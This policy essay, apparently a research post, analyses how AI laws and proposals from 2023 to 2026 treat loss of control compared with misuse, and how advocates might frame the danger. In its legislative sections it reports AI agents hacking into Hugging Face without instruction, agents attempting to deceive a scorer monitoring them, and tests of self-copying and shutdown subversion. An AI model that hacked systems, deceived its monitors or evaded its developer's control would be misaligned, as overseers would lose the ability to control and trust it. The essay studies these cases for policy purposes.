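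Soares didn't name anyone who would have switched, and he said he had no firm opinion on whether his version would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters at the time that it would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admitted that this memory could be hindsight. So the two men disagree less about the vote than they first seem to. Their remaining disagreement is over whether a bolder bill that failed would have done more good than a milder one that nearly succeeded. Another commenter accepted both that a stronger bill was not politically feasible and that having no bill at all would have been better than what happened.

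Newsom's veto message partly supports each side. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He thought that smaller models might be just as dangerous, that the bill could give people a false sense of security, and that its criteria left out whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

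The last point makes sense for an ordinary technology, which is dangerous when someone uses it in a hospital or a power station, but much less sense for a system that might escape during its developer's tests. That supports Soares's suspicion that the main worry had not got through. But Newsom never complained that the bill was too weak on extinction, and a governor's stated reasons may not be his real ones. Cruz and Vance are weak evidence about the veto, since neither had any say in it.

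### The same governor signed SB 53

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047 in what it demands but plainer about loss of control. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

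- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Weapons come first, but two of the three items concern a system acting by itself. The second also covers some misuse, because a criminal might have started the system.

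SB 53's duties are mostly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The plan must cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight, which answers part of the objection to rules that begin at release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law doesn't require a shutdown switch or an outside audit, and it lacks SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care.

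Soares and his friend had been arguing about both how much the bill demanded and how openly it named the danger. SB 53 separates these questions because it demanded less than SB 1047 but named loss of control more openly. The less demanding bill became law, as the friend and Shlegeris would have predicted. Newsom signed it despite its more open language, which is slight evidence against the idea that drafters must keep quiet about loss of control. But SB 53 doesn't mention extinction either, and Soares would probably object that it repeats the main mistake by treating the danger as something paperwork can manage.

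By September 2025, AI models had improved, Anthropic had endorsed the new bill, and a group of experts Newsom had consulted had recommended transparency rules. Any of these could have mattered more than the wording.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can depend on a law's exact wording. SB 53 was in force by then and OpenAI is a large developer, but the law counts "loss of control" as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer that they believed was checking them, which might qualify. However, the clause excludes tests designed to produce such deception, and it requires evidence that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue either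 way about whether the clause applies. SB 1047's wording, which required no injury or deception, would have left less room for argument.

### New York and Brussels

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with its sponsors. The version legislators first passed covered what it called critical harm from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model that "acts with no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of either.

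The final version, which the legislature settled in 2026, largely follows SB 53. Loss of control stayed in the definition throughout, as harm by autonomous systems. But the strongest remedy, a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, was removed for both weapons and autonomous systems. Developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, much faster than California's usual deadline, and a new state office will oversee them.

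The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, defines loss of control most directly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its safety chapter lists loss of control second among four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always consider, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and before cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also lists possible sources of loss of control, including misalignment, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals and AI that improves itself.

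A company that signs the code must test for each of these risks, decide in advance what level it will accept, and hold back or change any model that exceeds that level. It must also report the results to the European Commission's AI Office and usually bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the AI Act's underlying duties in some other way.

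The European text does almost everything that someone afraid of loss of control could want from a rule that begins with weapons. Its weakness is timing, because the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. It is doubtful whether they would have covered the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face attack.

### Two institutes drop "safety" from their names

The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023. Each removed "safety" from its institute's name in 2025, and some advocates feared that the work on loss of control would be dropped too.

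Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government wrote that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change reduced the institute's work on everyday harms more than its work on any other subject it had started with.

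In his speech in Munich, Kyle also warned that losing oversight and control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that governments had to avoid it no matter what. The institute's later work fits that warning better than the examples in the announcement. In April 2025 it published tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves onto new computers without permission. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under control, with money from the Canadian government and several companies. A year later its routine testing led to the incident in which agents attacked real people and organisations.

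Loss of control had been among the institute's priorities since its founding paper in 2023, before the change of name. The new name and the press release alone would have misled a reader about what the staff were doing. The institute has no power to compel anyone, though, and AI companies give it access voluntarily.

The American change went deeper. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and malicious behaviour. Biden's order had listed evasion of human control alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but Lutnick's list left it out. The word "demonstrable"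 also made it harder to argue for work on loss of control, which by mid-2025 had been seen mostly in laboratory tests.

The government began to address autonomous AI again within weeks, as a technical matter. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, with the centre as a partner. In January 2026 the centre asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. Its list of threats included models that pursue misaligned objectives even though nobody has tampered with them.

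By late 2026, adding loss of control to the centre's remit would not have achieved much, because the centre had bigger problems. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story, describes a body with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. According to two former officials, staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection might bring more money and influence.

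The government has also renamed the centre again. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The proposals of September 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders had put loss of control into a bill before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone. His office published the March 2026 draft, which would have halted the building of data centres. Its findings quote the 2023 open letter's question of whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and mention the call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence.

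Sanders's next proposal made superintelligence the main subject. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office and dated 3 September, announced a bill to stop companies "building machines humans cannot control". According to Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

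When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, they described the first test differently. The release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a banned system as one that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains". The practical difference is large, because the earlier description would have covered a model that merely equals people at many tasks, while a developer could argue for years about whether a model exceeds them in most domains.

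Neither test depends on who is giving the orders, so the bill would ban a superintelligence that obeyed a dictator as well as one that obeyed nobody. Greg Casar, the House sponsor, spoke of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", and according to the release, the bill would halt work on AI that could develop biochemical weapons. The bill starts from loss of control, but like most of the bills that start from misuse, it covers both dangers.

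It imposes far heavier duties than any of the other texts. Companies would have to pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would need its approval to release a model. Officials would monitor frontier models at every stage, including before release, and supervise the removal of abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". A company that broke the ban could lose its right to exist, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this prison term to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

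The bill has very little chance of passing soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that the Republican-controlled Congress has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in their own names. One of them, DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

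President Trump chose a voluntary approach. In June he created a process for developers to share models with the government before release if they wished, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

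The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that companies are to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Lutnick had given the American centre almost the same three subjects in 2025. The accord adds the word "alignment" and a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their own agents two months earlier, and the promise closely describes those events.

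The promise also applies during training, which is when OpenAI's agents got out. It is narrow in another way, because a system can escape control without breaking into anything, for instance by persuading staff to give it more access.

Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor that separately check its controls, and a committee of independent directors that hears from both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord is not legally binding, though the companies accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

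The administration's vocabulary could cause trouble for the bill's supporters. According to Business Standard, an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Sanders and Casar use "superintelligence" to mean a system that nobody should build, while the White House uses it to mean AI in general, including the chatbots people already use. A voter who adopts the White House's meaning could easily think the bill would ban those chatbots too.

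### Left out, included or added later?

Nine of the ten texts put people's misuse of AI first, or list kinds of attack usually associated with it. Six of those nine also cover harm by an AI system acting on its own. The senators' framework and the American centre's new remit left that harm out. The British institute's announcement gave examples only of misuse, but the minister and the institute's staff continued to address both dangers.

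On this record, policies that begin with misuse do not usually leave out loss of control. The fear that officials who had built careers around a rule could not widen it also looks exaggerated so far. Wiener's second bill covers loss of control more plainly than his first. The White House dropped the subject in 2025 but fifteen months later signed a text that covers part of it.

The 2023 US executive order on AI covered loss of control, but a new president revoked the order. A clause that gets into policy can still be removed later, and an executive order is easier to revoke than a statute.

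The critics have a stronger case about remedies. Someone who expects an uncontrollable system to kill everyone wants companies to stop before they build it. Of the ten texts, only the Sanders and Casar bill would make them stop, and it is also the only one that puts superintelligence first. The California and New York laws mention the danger but require plans and reports, and Soares made a similar complaint about SB 1047. The EU code is stronger because it requires companies not to proceed with a model if they judge its risk unacceptable, though they set that threshold themselves.

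### Why the record cannot show what framing did

Some of these ten texts draw on others, so they are not independent cases. The AI Act borrowed from the Bletchley Declaration, SB 53 reworked SB 1047, and New York copied much of SB 53. If one drafter in California had left out the clause on autonomous conduct, two later laws might lack it too, and the count would be quite different.

The order of a list is also poor evidence of how advocates argued for it. Weapons may come first because they are familiar, because an earlier text put them first, or because lawyers find them easier to define. The advocates who met the legislators may have talked mainly about something else.

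Who helps draft a bill may matter more than how it is framed. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was among the sponsors of SB 1047, and its leaders feared both misuse and loss of control. A bill can open with bioweapons and still address loss of control because someone who worries about it helped write the later provisions. If drafters do matter more, advocates would benefit from staying involved in the drafting, whichever danger they raise first. Perhaps no such person helped draft the senators' framework, or one did and lost the argument.

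Too much else changed between 2023 and 2026 to isolate the effect of advocates' choice of danger. Governments changed in London and Washington, models became much more capable, and agents attacked real companies. The attack on Hugging Face probably influenced the accord's promise about hacking more than anything advocates had said. By then, some advocates had stressed misuse for years and others extinction, so we can't know what would have happened in the summer of 2026 with only one of those groups.

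Drafts and letters would help. If the clause on evading control entered SB 53 after a particular meeting, the people who were there could say what persuaded them. Researchers could also ask the staff behind the senators' framework whether they considered a fifth risk and, if so, why they rejected it. But even a complete archive would cover only written proposals, so it wouldn't show whether years of talk about terrorists had kept a legislator from ever thinking of a limit on development.

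## Can one campaign use both framings, and how should it decide?

A law can address both terrorists' use of AI and uncontrollable AI, but a campaigner may have only half an hour with a senator or one line on a placard. Campaigns that want to use both framings can state both dangers in one message, begin with a nearer harm and move on to autonomous AI later, or tell different audiences about different dangers.

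### Both dangers in one message

A combined message can be short. An advocate might say, "AI systems can now break into companies' computers. Criminals will use them for that, and in July 2026 some of the systems did it without being asked." Both dangers involve the same ability to hack, so the listener has only one new thing to learn, and the advocate doesn't hide either danger.

There is little sign that one worry about AI crowds out another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume it does not, and cites the Zurich experiments with headlines about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, do report one contrary result. In the second of their three experiments, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms about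 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was borderline significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in their third and largest experiment.

Remedies are harder to combine, because many measures help against only one of the dangers. A message about both dangers works best when the campaign requests a measure that helps against both, such as outside testing or incident reporting. The message may still fail with listeners who find one danger absurd and then trust the warning about the other less.

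### Everyday harms as a way in

In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the movement will stay that small unless it takes up what already worries people, such as jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. On this view, the movement needs to address everyday harms to get extinction onto the agenda.

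John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries most about extinction, told Transformer, "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the local school, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT and an older child wants to leave college for construction work. Sherman wants advocates to actively take up all of these concerns.

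Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, calls such concerns "symptoms" of a single problem, which is that a few investors and executives answer to nobody. He also argues that Congress will eventually pass AI legislation, and that the organised groups that take part will shape it. A campaign that opens with everyday harms can recruit people who think the extinction argument is wrong, or who suspect it helps AI companies advertise their products.

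A campaign about one harm can help to produce a law that later reaches others, and Britain offers a precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell took her own life in 2017, her father campaigned against harmful material on social media, and a coroner later found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers far more than self-harm material, and the government has since moved to bring AI chatbots under it. But the Act has always been about what online services do to their users, and going from that to a system that escapes its developer is a much bigger change of subject.

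Campaigners can move from some everyday harms to the danger of autonomous AI more naturally than from others. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, nobody at the company wanted that, and a parent may well ask why the company couldn't prevent it. The answer is that developers train these systems without fully controlling what they learn, which is also where the argument about loss of control starts. A noisy data centre doesn't prompt that question, and neither does a fake sexual image, which is ordinary misuse.

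Little direct evidence supports the staged approach. Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant only one kind of headline, so their experiments did not test whether reading about job losses makes someone more willing to hear about extinction. In the Engagious focus groups, everyday harms did not win conservatives over until the script added the Hugging Face story. PauseAI had little success recruiting artists through the issue of copyright.

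### The second step may never come

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national ban on building data centres. It would have lasted until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill defined neither "safe" nor "effective", and calls safety advocates a "very junior partner" in the coalition behind it. When the sponsors presented the bill, Sanders spoke at length about risks to human survival, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

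Transformer asked whether the concern about extinction would survive if she succeeded Sanders as leader of the populist left. Sanders himself took the second step quickly, introducing a bill with Greg Casar to ban superintelligence six months later. But he already feared extinction in March, so this shows only that the data centre bill didn't stop him from asking for more, not that it changed anyone else's mind.

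In *The Flood* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie who writes about the politics of AI, describes advertisements that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, ran against a politician named Trahan in a dispute over preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. By his account, the advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings without discussing its merits for safety. One closed with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The group may have judged that defeating a bad deal came first, but viewers would have learned nothing about the danger that safety advocates fear most.

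Members of a coalition may want incompatible things even if they stay together. In August 2026, Leicht said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that mass unemployment would lead people to demand that companies stop deploying AI, not that they stop developing it. A government could meet those demands by keeping AI agents out of offices while the companies kept building stronger systems for their own use. Such a restriction would not cover the companies' internal work, which is where OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

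Allies can also disagree about whether AI works. In the comments on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, one participant says that much of the left now regards AI as a scam, whereas safety advocates fear it because they expect it to be extremely powerful. Another replies that the left is broad and includes many people who fear the worst, and that safety advocates missed an opportunity by avoiding the left. A campaigner who thinks AI is useless can still march against a data centre, but will struggle to explain to a legislator why AI might escape human control.

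*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests the concentration of power and wealth as common ground for a coalition. This issue suits advocates who fear a coup by a government or an AI company, but is a weaker fit for concerns about loss of control, because an obvious way to spread power is to let more people build and own advanced AI, and each new developer could lose control of a system.

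### Leicht's case against a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht thinks these problems are a reason not to build a popular AI safety movement at all. Leicht's premise is that complicated arguments about misuse and loss of control will not draw large protests, so organisers would have to draw on fears about work, the environment, inequality and technology companies. Those causes have more supporters and simpler demands, so they would probably come to dominate the movement.

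A movement also holds together by fighting for something specific, but useful AI policy keeps changing. Leicht's examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation. Neither demand makes sense any longer, but supporters who had marched for one might treat a change of course as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI campaigners have no comparable measure, and might even celebrate a company's decision to stop releasing its best models, although the company could keep using them internally with less outside scrutiny.

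Leicht also fears that organisers would damage existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he attributes this partly to the opposition looking spontaneous. If safety donors had spent the previous year creating protest groups, the ban's supporters could have called the opposition manufactured. Politicians care about 5,000 campaigners mainly as a sign of what many more voters think, and a group assembled by donors is weak evidence of that.

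Leicht's last worry is that the public will blame every safety organisation for a movement's worst moments. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism did not bring a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

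Leicht is most convincing about capture, and the data centre bill fits his prediction. He is less convincing when he says the movement has no single goal as ambitious as Brexit. ControlAI and MIRI want governments to prohibit superintelligence, which is at least as ambitious and does not depend on a particular threshold. Leicht told ChinaTalk in August 2026 that he doubted safety would become a major political issue, and within weeks senators held a hearing on rogue AI. The vote on state laws can support either side. A coalition with many motives can defeat a bill because its members need to agree only on what they oppose, but writing a law requires much more agreement.

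He would prefer narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists on copyright or workers on jobs. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He says such groups are harder to capture, and that they expose safety organisations to less guilt by association if nobody can identify them as mainly about safety. But if safety donors set up these groups for that reason without disclosing it, critics could make the same accusation of manufactured support. The groups would need to disclose their funders and have members who care about the stated issue for its own sake.

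### Different messages for different audiences

A campaign can also tell conservatives about foreign hackers, trade unions about jobs and computer scientists about misalignment. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* supports a version of this, arguing that AI advocates should give each political side its own reason to care. It blames the polarisation of climate policy partly on industry lobbying and partly on activists who took up every other left-wing cause. It argues that AI advocates should leave unrelated causes alone because these would make them less credible, just as an astronomer who had found an approaching asteroid would look less credible if she kept posting about zoning.

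Tailoring a message becomes risky when the audience can tell that the speaker has adopted its values for the occasion. Leicht's *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (May 2025) describes AI policy groups that had worked comfortably with the Biden administration and then rushed to sound Republican. Some labelled a project "America First" merely because it was in America. Leicht argues that officials recognise such moves and come to see a group they had trusted as a neutral source of expertise as one more lobbyist. He thinks the most likely outcome is that the group fails to influence Republicans but sounds so much like them that Democrats also reject it when they return to power.

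Borrowed language can also support policies that the borrowers oppose. AI policy groups had repeated for months that America must win the AI race. The Trump administration then used the same argument when it scrapped Biden-era limits on chip exports and cleared the way for large sales to the Middle East, which most of those groups opposed.

A campaign can still choose examples to suit the listener. Leicht accepts that some groups share real priorities with Republicans, such as competing with China or protecting American workers, and should say so. Problems arise when the messages contradict each other, as when a group tells one office that America must build superintelligence first and another that nobody should build it. A group can tell one office about hackers and another about runaway agents if it would be content for each to read the other's briefing. Staff move between offices and advertisements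 end up online, so a campaign should assume that its audiences will compare what they were told.

### A model with invented numbers

Advocates who cannot agree on a framing may disagree about the dangers, about politics or about which measures work. A simple model separates these questions. It gives each framing the value

p(mM + aA)

where p is the chance that governments adopt the measures the framing supports. M is the expected loss from misuse, meaning the chance of each disaster multiplied by the harm it would do, and A is the expected loss from autonomous AI. The shares of those losses that the measures would prevent are m and a. All the inputs below are invented.

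| Framing | p | m | a | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.2M + 0.025A |
| Autonomous AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02M + 0.06A |
| Autonomous AI, after incidents | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.035M + 0.105A |

The misuse framing is better than the autonomous-AI framing when 0.2M + 0.025A > 0.02M + 0.06A. This simplifies to 0.18M > 0.035A, which holds when A is less than about 5.1 times M. Someone who thinks loss of control is half as likely as a misuse disaster but would do twenty times as much harm should lead with autonomous AI, because A is then ten times M. Misuse is the better lead for someone who expects the two losses to be about equal.

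Suppose that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face make legislators more willing to act on autonomous AI, raising p for that framing from 0.2 to 0.35. The threshold falls to about 2.1. An advocate who puts A at three times M should then switch to the autonomous AI framing, even though their view of the two dangers hasn't changed. The incidents might also help the misuse framing, since they showed how well AI can hack. If p for misuse also rose, from 0.5 to 0.65, the threshold would be about 3.1, and the same advocate would have a slight reason to stay with misuse.

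The result depends heavily on the share of autonomous-AI losses that rules against misuse would prevent. At a share of 0.05, the original threshold is 5.1. At 0.1 it is 18, and from 0.12 upwards the misuse framing is the better choice however large A is. Advocates might make more progress by working out what a particular bill would do about an agent that attacks without being told to than by arguing about the size of the danger.

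### What the model leaves out

The model considers each campaign on its own, but the first campaign changes the chances of the next. Suppose advocates will campaign about autonomous AI later in any case, with a 20 percent chance of success, and that the measures don't overlap. Suppose also that passing a law against misuse first would create a capable agency and raise that chance to 30 percent. The law has only a 50 percent chance of passing, so campaigning for it adds 5 points on average to the later campaign's chance of success, and the threshold rises from 5.1 to about 9.3. If officials would instead believe that the law had dealt with AI, and the later chance fell to 10 percent, the threshold would drop to 3.5. Much of the disagreement between Soares and his critics is about which of these effects to expect.

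Staged campaigns need a similar calculation. Suppose a direct campaign has a 20 percent chance of winning rules on autonomous AI, while one that opens with jobs has a 50 percent chance if it later reaches autonomous AI and no chance otherwise. The staged campaign is more likely to win the rules only if its chance of reaching that subject is above 40 percent. Organisers could improve that chance by setting a date for the switch to autonomous AI before they begin.

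An advocate who wrongly predicts a biological attack or an AI takeover by a certain year will also find it harder to win the next argument. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* describes credibility with outsiders as something the whole movement shares. If so, one group's mistake makes all the others less credible, and a group that considers only its own credibility will take too many risks. Advocates can limit the damage by describing what would make a disaster possible instead of naming a year.

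The two framings in the table also support separate measures, while *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that extinction and lesser harms call for broadly similar actions. Suppose a package of outside testing, incident reporting and rules for internal use had a 40 percent chance of adoption, and would prevent 30 percent of losses from misuse (M) and 20 percent of losses from autonomous AI (A). Its value would be 0.12M + 0.08A. That is higher than the value of the original autonomous-AI framing whatever the size of the dangers, and higher than that of the misuse framing once A is about 1.5 times M.

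Such packages are harder to find than these figures suggest, because measures often fit one threat closely and can fail to carry over even from one kind of misuse to another. Leicht told ChinaTalk that American policy had become too focused on hacking after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. Giving defenders early access to a model lets them repair their software before criminals get the model. Early access would do far less against a model that could design new pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against all of them in advance.

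Finally, a deceptive campaign would score highest under the formula if deception raised p enough. Because advocates have a duty not to mislead, they have to rule out deceptive campaigns before comparing the rest. Sherman's side roads are not deceptive, because he says openly where he wants them to lead.
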